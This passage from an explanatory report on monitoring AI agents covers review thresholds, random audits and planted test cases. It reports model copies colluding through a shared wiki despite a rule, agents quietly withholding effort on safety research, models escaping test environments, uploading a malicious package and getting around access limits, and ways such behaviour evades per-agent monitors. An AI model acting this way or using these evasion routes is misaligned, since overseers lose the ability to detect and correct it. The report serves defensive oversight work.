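The absolute threshold is clearly better at showing the size of the problem, but the 3,800 sessions it flags may not all be read. Reading the 3,300 outside the top 500 would cost about $66,000 and uncover about 2,800 more bad sessions. That is $23 per bad session found, far below the usual $760, but the work would take over 800 hours. Once reviewers have learned from the first few dozen sessions what is going wrong, it probably makes more sense to pause the agents and look for the common cause.

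### Copies of a model that share quiz answers

Experiments suggest that many copies of a model can break a rule in the same way. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model take the same four-question quiz. Each question asked what share of workers in a certain US state had construction jobs. The correct answers were random numbers, so no copy could know them from training. Each copy had private notes with two of the four answers.

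The copies could also use a public wiki with no search function or list of pages, so a copy had to type a page's exact title to read it. In each round, every copy could write on one page and then read one page before it had to answer. The instructions forbade sharing answers or using anyone else's, and didn't mention that the other players were copies of the same model.

To measure the collusion rate, the researchers took the questions whose answers were missing from a copy's notes and counted how often the copy answered correctly after reading the answer that another copy had written on a page. This could happen only if both copies chose the same page title, which makes the title a Schelling point.

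With just two copies, the collusion rate depended heavily on the model and on which parts of the rule the instructions included:

| Model | Full rule | Only sharing forbidden | Only using forbidden | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 28% | 35% | not run |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 33% | 34% | not run |

Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed the full rule completely. Its 25% result without the rule shows that its copies could find each other, but it isn't misbehaviour, because nothing then forbade sharing. Gemma 3 27B acted much the same under every version of the rule.

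The researchers also tested 14 models in groups of 16 copies. The rule lowered collusion in eight models and made no clear difference in four, while Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-120B colluded slightly more with the rule. Two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely touched the wiki and almost never colluded, with or without the rule. Without the rule, more capable models colluded about as much as less capable ones.

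Larger groups colluded more. Across five models that played in groups of every size, the average rate under the rule rose from 17% with two copies to 56% with 128. Gemma reached 93%. One reason is simple arithmetic. If each copy that knows an answer has a chance π of having posted it under the title that another copy looks up, the chance that at least one of h such copies has done so is

1 − (1 − π)^h.

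For Qwen3-8B, if π were 21% for every copy, the rate in a group of 16, where eight copies know each answer, would be 85%. The measured rate was 58%, largely because π varies between copies. A copy that looks under an unusual title, for example, finds nothing however many others are posting. When Tan and colleagues allowed for this variation, they could use the behaviour of pairs to predict the rates of groups of up to 16 copies to within about 2 percentage points in most cases.

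In groups of 32 or more, most models colluded more than results from pairs predicted, partly because copies reacted to what others had written. In groups of 64, Gemma copies posted their own next answer 38% of the time when they had just read a page with 16 to 31 notes, and 68% of the time when the page had 32 to 63. Agents may therefore be less likely to follow a rule when they can see many others breaking it.

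These results show how a peer comparison could go wrong. Copies of Qwen3-8B that knew an answer posted it in 86–90% of cases. If a monitor compared the copies by their number of such posts, one that posted would be only 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations above the average, while one that obeyed the rule would be 2.5 to 3 below it. Copies of Qwen3-32B posted in only 3–7% of cases, so those that did would be at least 3.6 standard deviations above the average. Posting would therefore look normal in the first group and unusual in the second, but an absolute rule against posting answers would catch it in both.

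Mixing models reduced collusion because the two models tended to choose different titles. Two copies of Qwen3-8B chose the same title 30% of the time and two copies of Gemma 64%, but a Qwen copy and a Gemma copy did so only 5% of the time. A group of eight Qwen and eight Gemma copies had a collusion rate 6 points below the average of the two single-model groups. The reduction was modest because copies of the same model still chose matching titles.

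The quiz is artificial, and the largest groups consisted only of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. But agents in real use have also found ways to communicate. In 2026, agents at OpenAI used what METR (2026) describes as an unsanctioned "message board".

### Doubts in a shared notebook

In a case from Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, agents influenced each other openly and without an apparent plan to deceive. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, describes the case in detail. Anthropic asked Claude agents to look for training data that seems harmless to monitors but makes a model trained on it misbehave. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to an automatic scoring system. Researchers mostly tracked the scores, the datasets and the agents' summaries.

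One agent noted in its reasoning that the task amounted to getting data past safety monitoring. It accepted that this was legitimate research, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only improve existing ones. It recorded the decision in the notebook, and several other agents then did the same. The scores still looked normal. After three days somebody noticed that progress was slow, read the notebook and found the explanation.

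It is debatable whether this was misbehaviour. The commentator thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an AI might reasonably hesitate to invent new ways to corrupt models, and suggests that Claude needs to feel free to refuse and say so. On this view, the real problem is that the agents held back without telling anyone. Anthropic is concerned that they withheld effort on safety research, that the reluctance spread, and that nobody noticed at first. This behaviour would be harder to detect in agents that didn't write down their reasons.

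No threshold on the automatic scores would have helped, because the scores measured dataset quality, not whether the agents were still trying anything new. Comparing the agents with each other on a better measure, such as the number of new techniques each one tried per day, would have made the first agent to stop stand out, but the comparison would have weakened as others followed. The group's daily total would have kept falling relative to its first day. A monitor that read the notebook could have found the decision as soon as the agent wrote it down.

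### When each agent's own record looks honest

Absolute thresholds can also fail when a monitor judges each agent separately, because agents can cause harm together while each one's record looks normal. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, prove this for a simple kind of auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid.

Suppose two bidders each make bids spread evenly between $0 and $100. If they bid independently, the winning bid averages $67. If they always bid the same amount, it averages only $50, and the seller loses a quarter of the revenue. Yet each bidder's own bids are still spread evenly between $0 and $100.

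The bidders can coordinate without exchanging messages during the auctions. They can share a secret key beforehand, use it to turn public information about each round into the same random number, and base their bids on that number. Two copies of one model may do something similar without a key, by reacting the same way to the same information.

Any test that examines one bidder's history and wrongly flags 5% of honest bidders will also flag a colluding bidder with a probability of exactly 5%, because the colluding bidder's history has the same probability distribution as an honest bidder's. More data doesn't help. In simulations with eight bidders, two of them colluding, tests of single bidders still had a detection rate close to 5% after 20,000 rounds, while tests that compared pairs of bidders could detect the collusion every time.

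The result depends on the shared random number being new in each round. If it carries over between rounds, each bidder's own bids also become related over time, and a test of a single bidder can detect that. Whether the colluding bidders gain what the seller loses also depends on the other bidders. If the others bid very predictably, the colluders may just lose more auctions.

In the running example, suppose that 100 sessions each carry out a small, ordinary-looking part of a data theft, and that their scores follow the same bell curve as those of honest sessions. The absolute threshold has a 0.5% chance of flagging each session and a 61% chance of flagging none of the 100. A top-500 list does no better, since it uses the same scores. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning has more evidence than a list of bids, and the proof covers it only if the reasoning also looks the same as an honest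 agent's.

### Testing behaviour jointly

The overseer has to look at several agents at once to find this kind of coordination. Suppose 100 agents each switch off a log on 2% of days. If they decide independently, about two of them do so on an average day, with a standard deviation of 1.4. If they are copies that always make the same decision, none of them does so on 49 days out of 50, and all 100 do on the remaining day. Each agent's record is the same in both cases, but the daily totals are very different.

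Weaker links between agents also show up in totals. If N agents each do something with probability q, and any two agents' choices have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is

N × q × (1 − q) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ).

Xu and colleagues measured such a link between real models. They gave each of 20 language models from 19 developers three different sets of instructions and let them bid on the same 200 orders. After removing what the orders' features could explain, they found a correlation of about 0.05 between versions of the same model with different instructions, and almost zero between different models.

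A correlation of 0.05 is hard to detect in any single pair because, over 200 rounds, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.07 in either direction. The finding therefore depends on combining many pairs. An overseer would need over 3,000 rounds to establish the correlation for one particular pair. But if the choices of the 100 agents in the example were correlated to the same degree, the standard deviation of the daily total would rise from 1.4 to about 3.5, which would become noticeable within weeks.

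The same correlation limits how much a large peer group can reveal about normal behaviour. When N agents have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent agents. At a correlation of 0.053, a thousand copies are worth about 19 independent agents, and adding more copies hardly helps.

Joint tests are difficult mainly because honest agents also act alike. If an update to a common tool makes logging crash, 50 agents may switch it off on the same afternoon for the same innocent reason. Subtracting what the task explains removes only some of this similarity. Xu and colleagues studied 24 days of real auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, with 39 bidders and nearly 78,000 bids. Pairs of bidders with no sign of conspiracy were often so strongly correlated that a test had to ignore correlations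 below 0.5 to 0.8 to keep its false positive rate at 5%. More data wouldn't lower this threshold, because the correlations come from real similarity between honest bidders, not from noise.

That limit is roughly 9 to 15 times the correlation between versions of one language model. The two figures come from very different settings, but a joint test calibrated on a population like the Ethereum bidders would miss such a weak correlation. Some of the bidders' similarity arose because 40 bidding identities belonged to only 23 operators. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to prove a conspiracy. An overseer of AI agents can easily do the same by recording which model, instructions and tools each agent uses. If an action is common among agents that share a component and rare among the rest, it makes sense to check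 that component first.

### Comparing with a group that the agents can't influence

A shared change becomes visible again if agents are compared with a standard outside the current group. The simplest such standard is past scores. If all ten maintenance agents move to an average score of 5, each is still about 18 scaled MADs above the previous month's median.

Comparing the whole group with its past can also reveal changes too small to see in any one agent. Suppose all ten agents' averages rise by 0.3. Each is only 1.3 standard deviations above its old level, which is unremarkable. But if the agents normally vary independently, the average of the ten is more than 4 standard errors above the old level. If they normally rise and fall together, the evidence is weaker, so the overseer should use past group averages to estimate how much the group's average normally varies.

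Like an absolute threshold, a reference group from the past flags agents whose honest work has changed. To tell such changes from misbehaviour, the company can have other agents do a sample of the current tasks. If their scores are also higher than usual, the work has changed; otherwise, the company's own agents have changed. With 200 sessions from each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.1, so a shift of half a point is easy to detect. The surge to 5,000 bad sessions raises the average by only 0.15, and detecting that reliably takes about 1,600 sessions from each group.

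The company should choose reference agents it has good reason to trust, preferably ones that run on another developer's model. An older version of the same model may share the fault, and then both groups would look equally normal. The quiz results give some support for using another developer's model, since Qwen and Gemma copies seldom chose the same title. But the results don't show that two developers' models would differ in more serious misbehaviour.

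### Using several different monitors

A monitor built on the same model as the agents may have the same standards for acceptable behaviour, and it might even coordinate with them. Tan and colleagues mention earlier research on whether two copies of a model, one writing code and the other checking it, can agree on a hidden signal for letting flawed code through.

A second monitor, like a second review stage, helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the company adds one that is as good as its first and averages their scores. If the monitors' errors were independent, the detection rate at a 0.5% false positive rate would rise from 66% to 95%. But Xu and colleagues cite a study of forecasting in which the errors of three independently developed models had correlations of 0.77 to 0.78. With a correlation of 0.77, the company's detection rate would rise only to 73%, and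 with identical errors it wouldn't rise at all.

Errors are likely to be more independent when monitors see different things than when two models read the same session. One monitor could read individual sessions, while another reads the places where agents can leave text for each other, such as notebooks, wikis and code repositories. A simple program could count how many agents take the same unusual action on the same day. In the quiz, a monitor that read one copy's session would see only what that copy wrote and the pages it opened, while one that watched the whole wiki could count how many notes gave away answers.

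## Combining the rules and checking the result

A ranking keeps the workload within what reviewers can read but hides most of a surge. A fixed cut-off reveals the surge but can flag more sessions than reviewers have time to read. Neither rule catches misbehaviour that gets a low suspicion score. The example company can reduce some of these problems by using both rules and also selecting some sessions at random.

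### Building the combined rule

The company can divide its 500 weekly reviews in five steps:

1. Write a short list of acts that the system always blocks or always sends to a reviewer, whatever the session's score. Suppose 50 sessions a week contain an act on the review list.
2. Draw 100 of the other sessions by lot, before looking at their scores.
3. Rank the rest by score and take the top 350.
4. Count the sessions that score above a fixed line, whether or not anyone reads them.
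5. If that count passes a trigger, bring in more reviewers.

The list should contain acts that do serious damage and are rarely needed for honest work. Anthropic added a rule of this kind after its cybersecurity incidents. A classifier now looks for models that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape from it, or unexpectedly gain internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Before that, Anthropic mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact.

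Suppose four of the 50 listed sessions are bad. Reviewers see all four, whereas they would have seen two or three using a ranking alone. The 350 ranked places contain about ten of the other 16 bad sessions, so reviewers see about 14 under the combined rule, compared with 13 under a plain top-500 list. This small gain depends on the assumption that four listed sessions are bad. If no bad session contained a listed act, reviewers would see about 12.

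Moving 100 reviews from the bottom of the ranking to the lottery loses only a little over one bad session every two weeks. A top-500 list contains 13.2 bad sessions on average, and a top-400 list contains 12.6.

| Part | Reviews a week | Covers what the others miss | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of acts | 50 | Known dangerous acts, even if they score low or many agents commit them | Anything its authors didn't foresee |
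| Ranked queue | 350 | Unforeseen acts that look suspicious | Low-scoring misbehaviour and most of a surge |
| Random audit | 100 | Common misbehaviour that scores low | Rare misbehaviour |
| Count above a fixed line | 0 | A rise in the number of suspicious sessions | Changes that don't affect scores |

Reviewers should get all 500 sessions in one shuffled pile, except for urgent ones, which they should see first. If reviewers know a session came from the lottery, they may expect it to be harmless and read it less carefully.

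### When to add reviewers

The fixed threshold fits naturally at a score of about 2.71, where the ranked queue normally ends. About 350 sessions score above it in an ordinary week, and with random variation, the count falls between roughly 313 and 387 in 95% of weeks. An alarm set at 400 sessions would therefore go off falsely only about once in five years.

The trigger would go off half the time if bad sessions rose from 20 to about 100 a week, or if the scores of honest sessions rose by just 0.05. The reviewers' verdicts show which has happened. If bad sessions have multiplied, the ranked queue contains nearly 60 of them instead of ten, and the company needs more reviewers. If honest sessions are scoring higher, the queue still contains about ten bad sessions, and the company should recalibrate the line.

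The trigger works only if the company has decided beforehand who will do the extra reading and who can approve the cost. In a surge as large as the one to 5,000 bad sessions, pausing the agents would be quicker than doing the extra reading.

### What a clean random sample proves

If 5% of all sessions are bad, the chance that 100 sessions drawn by lot include at least one is

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%.

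This is true no matter how low the bad sessions score. Suppose the 5% consists of misbehaviour that looks unusually harmless and scores a point lower than honest work. The ranked queue would include about one of these sessions every two weeks, while the random sample would include about five every week.

At the example's base rate of 0.02%, however, the chance is only 2%, so the random audit would find a bad session about once a year.

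By the rule of three, 100 clean sessions show with 95% confidence only that the bad rate is below about 3%. A company that reads 100 random sessions and finds nothing wrong could therefore still have almost 3,000 bad sessions a week. Adding up the samples from many weeks gives a tighter limit:

| Random sessions read, all clean | Highest bad rate still plausible | Bad sessions a week at that rate |
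|---|---|---|
| 100 (one week) | 3.0% | 2,950 |
| 1,000 (ten weeks) | 0.30% | 300 |
| 5,200 (one year) | 0.06% | 58 |
| 15,000 (nearly three years) | 0.02% | 20 |

The later rows are based on a constant bad rate, which is unlikely if the company changes its agents' model every few months.

They also assume that reviewers recognise every bad session. If reviewers recognise a share r of them, the limit for a small sample is roughly 3 / (n × r), where n is the number of sessions read. At the 13.6% recognition rate from the experiment with dangerous commands, a clean sample of 100 rules out only bad rates above about 22%.

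The random audit can therefore detect common problems, but it can't measure how many rare ones the monitor misses. A 0.1% chance of review is also too small to deter much misbehaviour.

### Dividing the budget by stakes and reversibility

So far the ranked queue has treated all bad sessions as equally harmful. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends monitoring agents more closely when their actions have higher stakes, are harder to undo, or draw on broader "affordances" (what an agent's tools and memory let it do). Handling financial data or changing critical code is high-stakes, while scheduling meetings and summarising text are low-stakes. Payments, deletions and sent messages are hard to undo, but work in a test environment is easy to discard.

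Reversibility matters because a review is worth only the loss it can still prevent. The first two factors suggest a division like this:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Top of the ranked queue, read within hours | Hold the action until a person or a second monitor approves it |
| Low stakes | Random audit | Automatic check before the action, random audit afterwards |

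Within the ranked queue, the company can work out how much extra attention high-stakes sessions deserve. Suppose catching a bad session prevents a loss of $100,000 if the agent has access to a production database and $10,000 otherwise. The company gains most when the last session it reads of each type has the same expected loss. In the running example the odds that a session is bad grow with its score s in proportion to exp(3s). A tenfold difference in losses therefore justifies a difference in cut-offs of

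ln(10) / 3 ≈ 0.77.

If a tenth of sessions have database access, cut-offs of about 2.12 for those sessions and 2.89 for the rest fill the 350 places. High-stakes sessions then make up nearly half the queue. Reviewers see about nine bad sessions a week instead of ten but prevent about $208,000 of losses instead of $187,000, so judging the change by the number of bad sessions found would lead to reversing it.

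The random audit can favour high-stakes work too. If the company draws 50 sessions from the 10,000 with database access and 50 from the other 90,000, each sampled session represents 200 in the high-stakes group and 1,800 in the rest. The company has to weight them accordingly when it estimates the total. But a clean sample of 50 rules out only rates of bad sessions above about 6% in either group.

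### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how a review in several stages can cover far more material than people could read. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs. The earliest dated from April. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

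Anthropic argued in its August risk report that its monitoring would probably reveal serious misbehaviour. thezvi objects that these incidents went unnoticed until events at another company prompted a search. That search missed the fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, including other evaluations, training tasks, and logs of agents started by other agents. The first stage scanned for signs of internet access, using a deliberately loose absolute rule that took little compute. It passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude, which found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. People would have needed 2.3 million hours to read those 9.2 million transcripts at 15 minutes each.

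Finding all four incidents is weak evidence of a high detection rate, because a search that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. The evidence is even weaker because the searchers already knew about these incidents and could choose what to look for based on them.

The number of incidents the search could plausibly have missed depends on its detection rate, D. If there were m further incidents, the chance of missing them all would be (1 − D)^m. With D at 90%, the search would have had a 10% chance of missing one further incident. With D at 47%, it would have had about an 8% chance of missing four. A large number of further incidents is therefore unlikely, unless they differ from the known ones in a way that hid them from the search.

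Incidents could have been missed at either stage. The first stage discarded about 472 million transcripts that Claude never reviewed. Reading a random sample of these would hardly help, because showing with 95% confidence that they contained fewer than ten incidents would mean reading about 122 million of them and finding no incidents. Planting artificial incidents among the transcripts would be much easier. If Anthropic planted 59 varied examples and the search found them all, Anthropic could be 95% confident that the search detects at least 95% of incidents like them.

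The result also depends on what counts as severe. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, some involving American government websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe, so they don't contradict the September result, which was only that there were no other cases of similar severity.

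The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) points out that few other developers could run a search on this scale, and that finding an incident from January still took until August. A search of old records can show how well monitoring worked, but it comes too late to prevent the harm.

### Warnings that reviewers dismissed

A reviewer can also dismiss a monitor's correct warning, as happened with some of Anthropic's flawed training environments. In spring 2026, during a pause on changes to its training environments, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems ranging from broken tasks to flaws that let a model cheat. It returned them to use only after repairs and a new check.

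Only about 3% of the sessions in the example's ranked queue are bad, so a reviewer who dismissed every session unread would be right about 97% of the time. The company should therefore judge reviewers by how many known bad sessions they recognise, rather than by the share of their verdicts that are correct.

A team can also have a second person reread some dismissed sessions. Suppose reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of the bad sessions they see in the ranked queue, or about two a week. Rereading 25 randomly chosen dismissed sessions each week would uncover one of these mistakes about every seven weeks, while rereading the 25 with the highest scores would uncover about one a week.

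The company can also require reviewers who dismiss a flag to cite evidence that the suspicious action was harmless, such as the message in which the user asked for it. This takes longer, so the company might require it only for high-stakes sessions or high scores.

### Why bad cases are hard to label

Some sessions are hard to judge even after a careful reading. For example, an agent might call a database function without checking the input for hidden commands, which leaves a security hole. If the agent wrote in its reasoning that the hole would help it escape, the session is clearly bad. Without that statement, the same code could be an ordinary mistake. The most skilful misbehaviour is therefore the hardest to label, because the agent doesn't write down its intent.

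In an early test of a classifier for intentional misbehaviour, researchers reread 25 sessions that it had flagged. They judged six to be real cases and five to be false positives, and couldn't decide about the other 14. The classifier's precision was therefore between 24% and 80%, depending on how many of the unclear cases were real.

Anthropic changed its assessment of the July incidents within six weeks. It first described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and they wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models had been reckless. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on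 what Claude said.

To reach the new verdict, researchers reread the transcripts, restarted the models from points partway through them, and edited the evidence to see whether the models' actions changed. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. It behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped its attack in the original run but continued it in most of the reruns. A correct label for one session can therefore be a poor predictor of what the same model would do next time.

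No company can investigate 500 sessions a week like this. Reviewers can instead record separately what the agent did, whether anyone had authorised it, and whether it seems deliberate. The first two questions are usually easier to answer, and a threshold meant to prevent damage may not need the third. Reviewers should also be able to choose "unclear", so that the company can report precision as a range. If they have to choose between "bad" and "honest", each reviewer will classify the unclear cases by habit.

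### Testing detection at the threshold in use

Before relying on a rule, the company should test it at the false positive rate it will use. AUC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide large differences between monitors at that rate. The table shows three monitors with an AUC of 0.98. Their scores for honest sessions are the same, but their scores for bad sessions have different averages and spreads.

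| Average score of bad sessions | Standard deviation | Detection rate at 0.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 2.37 | 0.5 | 34% |
| 3.00 (running example) | 1 | 66% |
| 4.74 | 2 | 86% |

AUC is almost no help in choosing between these monitors, even though the last one catches two and a half times as many bad sessions as the first.

Planted cases are the most direct way to measure detection, because the tester knows which sessions are bad. The tester should insert them where real sessions enter the system, rather than directly into the monitor, so that the test covers missing logs and sampling as well as the threshold.

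A relative threshold also requires planting only a few cases at a time, because planted cases can push each other off the list. If the company planted 1,000 in a single week, a top-500 list would catch only 42% of them, compared with 66% of bad sessions in normal use. Planting four a week for three months would give about 50 cases without noticeably changing the list. The company can test a surge separately by adding thousands of copies to a stored week of data.

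Planted cases are also likely to be easier to detect than real ones unless someone tries hard to disguise them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

### Replaying past cases

The company can also run a new rule on stored sessions. Anthropic did this with three of its incidents to see which of its monitors would have caught them. The two columns for the offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, show how much depends on whether it sees the model's reasoning:

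| Incident | Actions auto mode would block | Actions the offline monitor flags | The same, without the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 uploads a malicious package | 66% | about 1% | about 50% |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | 55% | about 50% | not reported |
| Internal model breaks into a company's systems | 7% | share not reported, but incident flagged | probably none |

Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to classify its actions as harmless. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor solves that problem, but the monitor could then miss the internal model's incident, which Anthropic thinks it flagged only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it. To catch all three incidents, a company would probably need to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and accept the extra false alarms.

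Anthropic also tested the classifiers that stop users from carrying out cyberattacks with Claude. These would have blocked all three incidents, but within the first 7,000 tokens, during instructions that described an attack exercise. They would presumably have blocked honest runs of the same exercise too. Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much. A replay of bad cases needs to include honest cases from the same kind of work, because a monitor that flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

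A replay can't show what an agent would have done after a block. Anthropic tried to find out by restarting the models from the point where auto mode would have stopped them. In only a few trials, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and ran into further blocks.

The company should compare an absolute and a relative threshold by applying both to the same past weeks. It should keep each week separate, because a session's rank depends on what else happened that week. The sample should include some unusual weeks, such as the first with a new model. Reviewers never judged most of the old sessions, so they will need to read some of them for the comparison. If a new rule flags 350 sessions in a past week and reviewers have already read 300 of them, someone has to read the other 50. Treating those 50 as honest would make the new rule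 look worse than the old one.

### What to report

A report on the combined rule might contain the following figures. They come from an ordinary week in the running example, except that the planted cases cover three months and the review times are invented.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: sessions with a score | 100,000 of 100,000 | |
| Sessions flagged by the list or the ranking | 400 | |
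| Honest sessions above the fixed line | 0.34% | 0.30–0.38% |
| Precision of the 400 flags | 3.5% | 2–6% |
| Bad sessions in the random audit | 0 of 100 | up to 3% |
| Planted cases that reached a reviewer | 34 of 50 | 54–79% |
| Planted cases that a reviewer recognised | 29 of 50 | 44–71% |
| Flagged sessions read within a day | 85% | |

The number of recognised planted cases is the best single measure, because a case counts only if every stage works. Its interval is wide, so the company can't use it to choose between two rules that differ by a few percentage points. Testing both rules on the same cases and looking only at those where they disagree helps somewhat. Even then, if one rule catches four cases that the other misses, and misses two that the other catches, the difference could easily be due to chance.

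Coverage should be reported separately for each kind of traffic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic that its monitor sampled at a rate of 0.2%. Average coverage across all traffic could have been much higher.

The share of sessions read within a day is a more informative measure of review time than the average. The average usually includes only sessions that someone has read, so it can look excellent while hundreds of others remain unread.

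Before it runs the test, the company should decide what results it will accept. Otherwise it will be tempted to decide that any result is good enough.

### Signs of failure in use

A rule that passed its test can still fail later. The following signs are cheap to check every week:

- The queue never clears. The fixed line may be too low for the number of reviewers, or the work may have changed. Reviewers should read the highest scores first while someone finds out which.
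- Precision is close to zero. The monitor may have stopped separating bad sessions from honest ones, reviewers may be dismissing everything, or the agents may have improved. In the running example, a week with no bad sessions among the 400 flagged has a chance of about one in a million if nothing has changed. Planted cases show whether the monitor and the reviewers still work.
- Precision is close to one. This may look like success, but it usually means that many more bad sessions lie just below the cut-off. Reading the next 50 sessions on the list will show whether they do.
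- One type of task produces most of the flags. If its flags are much less precise than the others, the monitor is probably mistaking ordinary work for misbehaviour, and that task needs its own threshold. If they are as precise as the others or more so, the agents doing that task may have a real problem.
- Flags stop, or become much rarer. The monitor may be switched off.

Anthropic missed the last sign for almost a year. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on conversations with the outside workers who rate Claude's answers. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of flags, so reviewers had nothing to look at. Anthropic later scanned the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse. If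 someone had sent a harmless test case through the same route each week, designed to trigger the classifiers, the missing flag would have revealed the fault in the first week.
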